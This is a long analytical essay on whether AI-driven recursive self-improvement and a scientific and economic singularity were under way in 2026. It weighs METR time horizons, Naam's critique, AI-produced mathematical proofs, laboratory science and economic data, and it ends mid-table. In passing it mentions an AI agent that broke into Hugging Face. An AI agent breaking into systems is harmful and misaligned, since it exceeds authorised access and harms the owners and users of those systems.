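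The equation also assumes that AI has entirely replaced human researchers, which hasn't happened yet. While AI is taking over from people, total research effort rises quickly, so progress can speed up even if r is well below 1. In that case, the acceleration fades once the takeover is complete and the easy ideas run out. Both sides should therefore expect a twofold speed-up at this stage, so METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

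### What is known about r

Nobody has a reliable current figure for r. Smith describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also show that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has cost more. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't exclude one, since ideas get harder to find in the r = 1.5 example too. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because a company that spends three times as much to go twice as fast has diminishing returns and is still accelerating.

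A shortage of computing power could keep the loop weak whatever the value of r. New ideas for training models have to be tested on chips, so if a company doubles its number of agents but not its chips, each agent can run half as many experiments. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, the agents made their discovery cheaply on small models, but it did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and experiments at that scale cost far more.

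OpenAI unintentionally produced some evidence on this point in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59.2%, but researchers shifted enough of it to other models to offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips.

The counterargument is that better software lets a company do more with the chips it already has. If a new method halves the computing power an experiment needs, the same data centre can run twice as many. METR's assessment provides some support for this, because progress at Anthropic sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before. But compute was still growing, and a company with a fixed number of chips might get very different results.

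### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR gives people with the relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives models the same tasks and calculates how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task much sooner than a person would, and it may fail some shorter tasks.

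*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest results. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the increase to 27 hours amounts to 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours.

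The gap may mean progress has sped up recently, but it could also come from changes in the test. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The November results include tasks that are much longer still. The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic puts Claude Sonnet 3.7, its leading model in March 2025, at an hour and a half, which would make the average doubling time 4.8 months.

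If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. That would transform many jobs, but a steady doubling time gives exponential growth, as in the r = 1 column of the table. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 0.79 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 17 months.

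The two paths would be hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings would take 10.8 months on the steady path and 8.7 on the shrinking one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. The test had too few long tasks to give a more precise estimate. METR's new tasks should help, but it may take several more generations of models before anyone can be confident about a change of this size.

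The doubling time seems to have shortened once, from seven months to about four, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards answers that pass a check. A good new training method can raise the pace once without any feedback from AI to AI research. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep shortening, with AI as the main cause.

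Even a rapid rise in models' time horizons might be misleading. A person who can manage a three-month project can usually manage a six-month one, because both require much the same ability to notice mistakes and recover from them. If models acquired that ability, their time horizons could rise sharply within a few months even if their other skills improved only a little.

METR's results also show the same pattern as Marcus's ten tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the useless evaluations came from the same set of tests. Automatic scoring works for much of AI research, but not for choosing what to score.

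### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the boom in cheap solar power, agrees that AI is helping to improve itself. In September, he estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the epidemic comparison, this means each patient currently infects 0.1 to 0.2 others. Each improvement in AI would then lead to a smaller one, and the whole series would add up to 11% to 25% more progress than the first improvement alone.

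Naam's reasons, as Smith summarizes them, include diminishing returns. Each gain in AI ability adds less speed, and companies need exponentially more chips and money to keep up the pace. Naam also thought that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and he saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since weakened that last point. The others could hold even if progress is accelerating, because a loop with strongly diminishing returns could still produce a temporary acceleration.

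Naam (2026) also argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that very large teams of agents would not greatly increase what AI can do. In the equation, this amounts to a low value of λ. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1 in the explosive example, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress would slow with each doubling.

Naam made his most concrete argument on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. One forecast implied that by September the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. In the company data, agents reached that success rate on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the forecast is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

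The comparison weakens the forecast more than it weakens METR's estimate. METR's 27 hours is the length of task that models complete half the time, so the length they complete 80% of the time must be shorter. The forecast was therefore too high even by METR's measure. It is fairer to compare METR's estimate with OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, since that rate is close to 50%. This comparison still suggests that the tasks agents can manage in real research are about a tenth as long as those they manage in METR's tests.

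The kind of work may explain part of this gap. Critics told Naam that some tasks in a company's records are impossible. A researcher may ask for something no method can deliver, or leave out information the agent needs. If more than a fifth of requests were like that, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Others suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam can't test that because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and he calls its redactions of METR's report irresponsible.

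Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Smith quotes him as arguing that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and that both let a system check its answers thousands of times in training. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. The parallel is strong for work like Anthropic's speed-up test but weaker for research that needs large experiments. A computer can check a proof for very little money, whereas the only sure way to check a new method for training a frontier model is to train one.

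The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research resembles the speed-up test and how much resembles the two rejected papers. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental: engineers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI could take over most of the work without ever becoming good at choosing research questions. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

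### Whether an explosion matters

Smith published Naam's essay on his blog but remains neutral on its conclusion. He now doubts that people who worry about AI safety should spend so much time on this question. In his September introduction to the essay, he wrote that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion. He said AI was already superhuman in many respects and would soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them regardless.

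He is right that many of the dangers don't depend on an explosion. The agent that broke into Hugging Face came from ordinary progress. Even in a true explosion, much of life would still move at its old speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that self-improving AI still could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

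But how long people have to prepare depends on the strength of the feedback. In the table's example, A improves a thousandfold in about four and a half years if r = 1.5, in ten years if r = 1, and in 35 years if r = 0.75. It would reach that level by 2040 only in the first two cases. Smith's forecast could still come true with a low r, because companies are also buying more chips every year, but they would have to keep finding the money and electricity for them.

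## Is science moving faster?

Researchers made discoveries before they had AI, so a claim that science has sped up needs a baseline. The best known comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research productivity as the rate at which a technology improves divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes laboratories and equipment as well as people.

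"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses computer chips as its clearest example of falling research productivity. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by roughly 35% a year. That rate held for four decades, but by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as much research to sustain it. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of about 7% a year. Across the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved every 13 years, according to the paper.

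Progress in a technology accelerates when its rate of improvement rises, as it would if chip growth went from 35% a year to 70%. Research productivity would rise in that case only if research effort, including computing, less than doubled. A company that replaced half its scientists with machines costing ten times their salaries might make more discoveries per scientist but fewer per dollar.

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, which offer a rough way to measure progress in a field with no equivalent of the transistor count. In 2026, AI systems began solving these problems in large numbers.

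### 722 papers in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics.

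The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that much thinking at $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the cost should include the failed attempts. If those cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost between $1,100 and $11,000, excluding the cost of developing the model. A month of a mathematician's time costs about as much, and some of these problems had occupied people for whole careers. By these figures, research productivity in this kind of mathematics has risen enormously.

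Some proofs were more secure than others. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof that a computer can check. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Some papers also depend on others. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions uses two other results from the release, and nobody had yet confirmed either.

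### How long the papers will take to understand

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that if a person had produced one of the proofs, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The blog Proofs and Prompts published first responses sent in by other mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on his own field, group theory, and found almost all of the field's major open problems there. He had expected this to happen perhaps a year later.

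Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric object with a more flexible one from another branch of mathematics. The model had found new uses for it, and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

Henry Wilton named three problems on the list that he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He expected that checking the proofs and trying to digest them would take months. Some papers are very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on the social network Mathstodon).

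OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the conjecture, and her husband, Aaronson, published her first impressions of the paper. She found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one key component achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. AI may therefore help mathematicians understand proofs faster, as well as produce them faster.

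The total amount of reading is manageable. If a specialist needed a month for each of the 722 papers, the whole set would take 60 years of work, which is little for a profession with tens of thousands of members. But only a few people may be qualified to read any one paper, and they had already planned other work for the year. Henry Bradford wrote that it was as if "the pace of events has outstripped us", which is close to Kahn's definition of the singularity.

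Wilton also pointed out that open problems help mathematicians measure progress. If AI solves the well-known ones, a count of solved problems will no longer measure much. Nicholas Williams added that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. The October release consists of answers to existing questions, so it contains little evidence about whether AI can do this.

### Navier–Stokes

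The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can. Under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. This is a mathematical singularity, like that of 1/(10 − t) at t = 10.

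According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century's worth, in less than four days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean version, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood it.

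Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a promising way to build such flows. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained their strategy on Mathstodon. It starts with a large, slow flow and adds a small ripple in one place. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, then the ripple amplifies an even finer one. Infinitely many of these stages must fit into a finite time, as Vinge's ever-shorter generations of machines would.

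Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had extended this method with considerable help from AI. They proved that several related equations, including the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid, can break down under a smooth force. They had spent weeks rewriting the argument for human readers, and Tao reports that outside events forced them to release it far earlier than planned.

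The two men dispute OpenAI's credit. *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports their allegation that the company used leaked details of their research. OpenAI denies having seen their work. If they are right, people chose the strategy and the agents did the enormous work of carrying it out. If OpenAI is right, its agents may have done more of the creative work, though they could still build on what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. Either way, AI greatly shortened the last stage of the proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster himself called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion.

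Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The value of a famous problem lies partly in the methods people invent while working on it. He did not expect a solution to transform weather forecasting or climate models, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do.

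In November Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy AI assistance, that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the new results by how well people have digested them. He puts the Euler result first, and its proof is one that people can read. Tao's fear may still prove right for other problems, but here mathematicians working with AI got further in only ten weeks.

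### The Riemann hypothesis

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was even faster. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as inputs. The inputs at which the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood cases, these zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero in this strip has a real part of exactly ½.

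Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the problem. In October OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip's width. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver at each edge, which narrowed along the strip.

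The size of that advance is easiest to see in counts of primes. The usual formula predicts how many primes are below a number x, and the result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is 10²¹, or about 5% of the 1.8 × 10²² primes below x. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the limit to roughly x^(1/2), which for the same x is 10¹², a billion times smaller.

This paper needed far more computing than the typical three hours. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of the result is only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can easily confirm that the computer checked the right claim. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving the result "without also getting RH".

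In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. October's result on the zeta function, which might have been the high point of a mathematician's career, follows easily from the hypothesis, so it was the best result of its kind for only a few weeks.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers constantly multiply large matrices in scientific work and AI. The school method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved the same result for themselves. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent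 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* and reports that the company has formalized the exponent in Lean.

If n is a million, n³ is 10¹⁸ and n^(9/4) is about 3 × 10¹³. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor, which was so large in earlier record-breaking methods that nobody could use them on a real computer. Theoretical advances can make little practical difference. Among October's results, Aaronson singles out a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It raises the log n in the old running time to the power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for a signal with 2¹⁰⁰ data points, more than any computer could store, this saves less than one operation in a trillion. Theorists value the result because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

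### A harvest or a new pace?

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős | OpenAI's Astra |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| 6 October | 722 papers on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| November | Breakdown without an outside force, for Euler and Navier–Stokes | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance |
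| November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI's AI |

A new tool can produce a burst of results that does not last. Researchers first use it to solve a backlog of problems, and later results depend on how quickly new problems arise that it can help solve. Mathematicians had built up a large stock of open problems, and part of October's release probably came from those that had just become solvable.

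Two facts suggest that this was more than a one-time burst of results. The model solved only about 9% of the problems it received, even counting partial solutions, so most remain for better models. The results also lead to new ones. The October paper on the zeta function had a follow-up within days, according to Leech and colleagues, and four other papers in the release cite it. The pace of mathematics has clearly risen, but it will take another year or two to see how much of the increase lasts.

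### Calculations in theoretical physics

TheoPhysEval provides similar evidence for theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of its 50 unpublished problems, each a well-defined calculation that would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model worked through Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with access to research and computing tools. EconoTimes reports an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

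No program can check a physics calculation the way Lean checks a proof, so experts had to examine the cases where a model's answer differed from theirs. Their review takes time, but much less than building a particle detector.

Physicists who can buy a day's calculation for $3 should be able to explore more theories. But this doesn't yet mean that physics is moving faster, because in much of physics an experiment has to determine which theory is true.

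### Where experiments set the pace

Clark's examples from outside mathematics include viruses that researchers designed with AI, drugs in trials, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. These are real advances, but physical tests take up much of the time in each case.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, Samuel King and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on DNA sequences instead of text and used it to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The model could write genomes quickly, but the researchers had to make the DNA and put it into bacteria to find out which ones worked. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced viable viruses. Bacteria grow in hours, so these experiments are among the fastest in biology.

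Trials in people are much slower. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and to choose the protein it acts on. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues report a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fallen by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but the groups were small. A larger trial has to follow patients for longer, and more computing power can't make their lungs respond faster.

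Automated laboratories can speed up the physical work of research. At Berkeley, a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab chose recipes, mixed powders, heated them and analysed the products without human help. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It took outside chemists months to find out what the laboratory had made. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought most of the successes were probably known compounds that the automatic analysis had misidentified.

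### Is there a measured rise outside mathematics and theory?

The most cited measurement is unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they began to use AI. In 2025 MIT, where he had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

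Counts of scientific papers are hard to interpret as a measure of progress. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not. This may be because productive scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. Chatbots can also increase the number of papers by speeding up writing, without adding discoveries. The study also found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics.

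Drug trials provide a better measure because they have clear criteria for success. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the industry average. The sample was small, and the drugs came from older AI systems. Still, the results would make sense if AI had become better at designing safe molecules but not yet at choosing what those molecules should do in the body.

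The public evidence that laboratory science has sped up still consists largely of examples. But a speed-up could have begun without yet affecting drug approvals. A drug usually spends years in trials, so approvals in 2026 mostly reflect choices that chemists made in the 2010s. Even if AI doubled the number of good drug candidates this year, approvals would not rise as a result until the 2030s.

### Why mathematics went first

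Machine checking lets developers automatically reward a model in training whenever its proof passes. It also lets the finished model make many attempts and discard the bad ones before a person sees them. For *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI looked for unsolved problems whose solutions a computer could verify, because experts take a long time to evaluate written papers and still make mistakes.

AI's success rate in mathematics was about as low as the rates in virus design and drug development. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of its problems, around 5% of the AI-designed viruses worked, and about 10% of all drugs that enter human trials reach patients, so each success takes roughly 10 to 20 attempts. The main difference is how much time and money a failure takes. In mathematics, a failure uses a few hours of computing. A failed virus uses some DNA and a few days of laboratory work, and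 a failed drug can take years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, though. More than half of October's results came without a complete Lean proof, and nobody had a formal checker for the physics calculations. Models trained on checkable problems seem to have learned to reason well where no program checks the answer. This supports Clark's view that ability spreads from one field to another, at least to other theoretical work. Marcus suspected in October that the mathematical model might not generalize at all, and the physics results count somewhat against that, although they came from a different OpenAI model.

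The successes in mathematics suggest an order in which scientific fields might speed up. Theoretical computer science and theoretical physics should come soon after mathematics, followed by work on enzymes, microbes and other things that researchers can test in days. Clinical medicine and the study of slow processes such as ageing should come last. Clark's claim already describes the first group reasonably well, but it is still a forecast for the others.

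Laboratory fields could move up that order if AI learned to predict which experiments will succeed. If the share of AI-discovered drugs passing Phase II rose from 40% to 60% and nothing else changed, including the speed of each trial, the same number of trials would yield 50% more new medicines. Researchers could measure the higher pass rate years before the drugs reached pharmacies.

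## Does the economy show a break?

Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies incorporating through Atlas, its service for setting up Delaware corporations, more than doubled in 2026. It also said that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump in its history, and that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

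The revenue figure matters most, because registering a company is easy. A sceptical post from the Financial Times's Alphaville newsletter (ftav, in *the silicon god delusion*) raises the possibility of "an epidemic of startups without customers". If most of the extra businesses had no customers, median revenue would have fallen. It rose, so many of the new businesses are earning money, unless Stripe counts only businesses that have made a sale.

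### What else could explain Stripe's figures

Patrick Collison had acknowledged in February that new businesses were already improving in 2025. Stripe reported in its annual letter for 2025 that businesses that joined that year grew about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024. Collison adds in *Atlas Year* that the median start-up incorporated through Atlas in 2025 earned 39% more in its first six months than its 2024 counterpart. These measures differ slightly from the one Stripe gave Kahn, but the gain in 2026 looks much like the gain in 2025.

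The number of new businesses is better evidence of a change this year. Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), from its spring conference, includes a chart of businesses launching on its platform each month since 2019. The line jumps at the start of the pandemic, stays at the higher level and then climbs steeply from January 2026. The speaker called the talk of a singularity "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit". The pandemic jump shows that business creation can move to a new level and stay there without AI as the cause.

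Some of the growth may come from Stripe's mix of customers. Founders anywhere in the world can use Atlas, and in 2025 the number using it grew fastest in Europe, by 48%. Collison guesses that more Europeans are learning that they can avoid their own country's paperwork by setting up an American company. An Italian founder who incorporates in Delaware instead of Milan raises Atlas's count without increasing the number of businesses in the world.

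Stripe also told investors that its customers outgrow the economy partly because of "selection effects", meaning that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. A comparison with its Dutch rival Adyen supports this. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen* (2026) puts revenue growth in the first half of the year at 41% for Stripe and 21% for Adyen, and notes that Stripe is unusually exposed to AI companies and start-ups. Adyen's growth is healthy, but the gap suggests that much of the growth Stripe sees comes from a boom among the kinds of businesses that choose it.

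A boom in AI companies' sales can also look bigger than it is. Suppose a start-up sells an AI service for $100 and pays $60 of that to the developer of the underlying model. If both companies use Stripe, Stripe processes $160 in payments, but the customer has bought only $100 worth of services, of which the start-up contributed $40.

### One-person firms

The Nasdaq Economic Institute's research covers the whole United States, so Stripe's customer mix doesn't affect it. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), applications to start a business from people who don't expect to hire anyone have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire have stayed largely flat. Kahn describes this as a 20% rise in one-person firms, but the figure is for applications. Some applicants will never start the business, and others will hire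 people later.

Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. That fits the institute's view that AI tools are causing the rise. But part of the rise appears to come from tax changes that pushed people who sell through Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Many of them were presumably already selling the same goods.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that entrepreneurs hire employees because finding, hiring and supervising outsiders for every job is expensive. In the Hoover Institution's *ai powered business formation*, a discussion of new research, a speaker applies this idea to AI, suggesting that the technology may be lowering the cost of working independently. A designer who can get her contracts, accounts and website from an AI system has less need for an employer or a staff.

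If that designer leaves an agency and serves the same clients alone, the country gains a business but no extra design work. A surge of one-person firms could therefore change how people work without raising output much. It could raise output more if many of the new owners sell things that nobody offered before. Telling these cases apart requires statistics on output, because the number of businesses rises in both.

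### Growth and productivity

American output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.4%. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months.

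Quarterly growth swings too much for one good result to establish a break. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the following quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year. The economist Menzie Chinn reports estimates of 2.9% for the current quarter in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026).

AI did contribute to third-quarter growth. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, the latter driven by AI data centre construction and software spending. But a new data centre adds to GDP as it is built, whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. Investment can therefore raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive, and this contribution disappears if the building stops.

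Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau will probably revise these figures up a little when it incorporates the higher GDP estimate.

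Productivity growth of 2.1% is close to the average since the Second World War. It is faster than the weak growth of the 2010s but slower than the rate of nearly 3% between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when companies were adopting the internet. The productivity figures alone do not suggest that anything extraordinary began in January.

Ordinary variation in productivity growth could hide a modest effect from AI. Suppose that growth in a typical year is about 1.5 percentage points above or below its average. The average over nine years is then uncertain by about half a point, so a lasting rise of one point would take roughly nine years to stand out clearly. A rise of five points would stand out within a year. The data are therefore good evidence against an economic singularity that has already transformed output, but weak evidence about whether AI has begun to raise productivity.

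### From ability to profit

AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than productivity. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

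Customers may get little benefit from such an agent until its success rate passes a certain point. For example, a client might let an agent try every project first and pay a freelancer to redo the failures. If the agent costs almost nothing but checking its work costs 20% of a freelancer's fee, then at a success rate of 2.5% the client spends 117.5% of what freelancers alone would cost. At 21% the client spends 99%, and at 41.3% about 79%. In this example, agents went from adding 17.5% to the client's costs to saving about a fifth in 13 months, and most of that saving became available only in November, too recently for national statistics to show it.

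Even when people use AI heavily, much of the gain can fail to reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A team with both increases would produce less than half as many releases per unit of coding as before. Downloads did not keep pace either, so some of the additional software may have had few users.

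In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, which counts against a sudden spread of benefits during the year. But this share includes every company that reported an effect of any size, so it would not change if a company's gain grew from 1% to 10% of profit. Competition can also hide a gain. If every accounting firm halves its costs and then its fees, clients benefit but the firms' profits may not rise.

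Some companies that replaced people with AI have hired people again. Klarna, a payments company, said in May 2025 that it would recruit people for customer service after cost-cutting lowered quality. That August the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 jobs, which it had made after introducing an automated system for answering calls. Both cases are more than a year old and involved weaker models, so they mainly show that managers can overestimate what a system will do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reports that Clark acknowledged AI was already eliminating some jobs in customer service and call centres.

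### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth speed up sharply. He worked out what this would look like in ordinary statistics, using tests that depend on how easily information and machines can replace other things.

The economy's growth rate is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose an information sector grows 30% a year and everything else grows 2%. If information makes up 5% of the economy, total growth is 3.4%. If its share rises to half, total growth reaches 16%. But prices often fall in fast-growing sectors, and if they fall fast enough, the sector's share of spending never rises. Farming, for example, became much more productive but shrank as a share of the economy.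 Nordhaus therefore checked whether people were spending a growing share of their money on information goods as prices fell.

A singularity could also start on the production side. Normally, a business that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them. If machines can easily replace workers, that limit disappears, and machines can produce more machines without a matching rise in labour. Productivity should then grow faster, the capital stock should grow faster than output, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital.

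| What Nordhaus looked for | His result | Signs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
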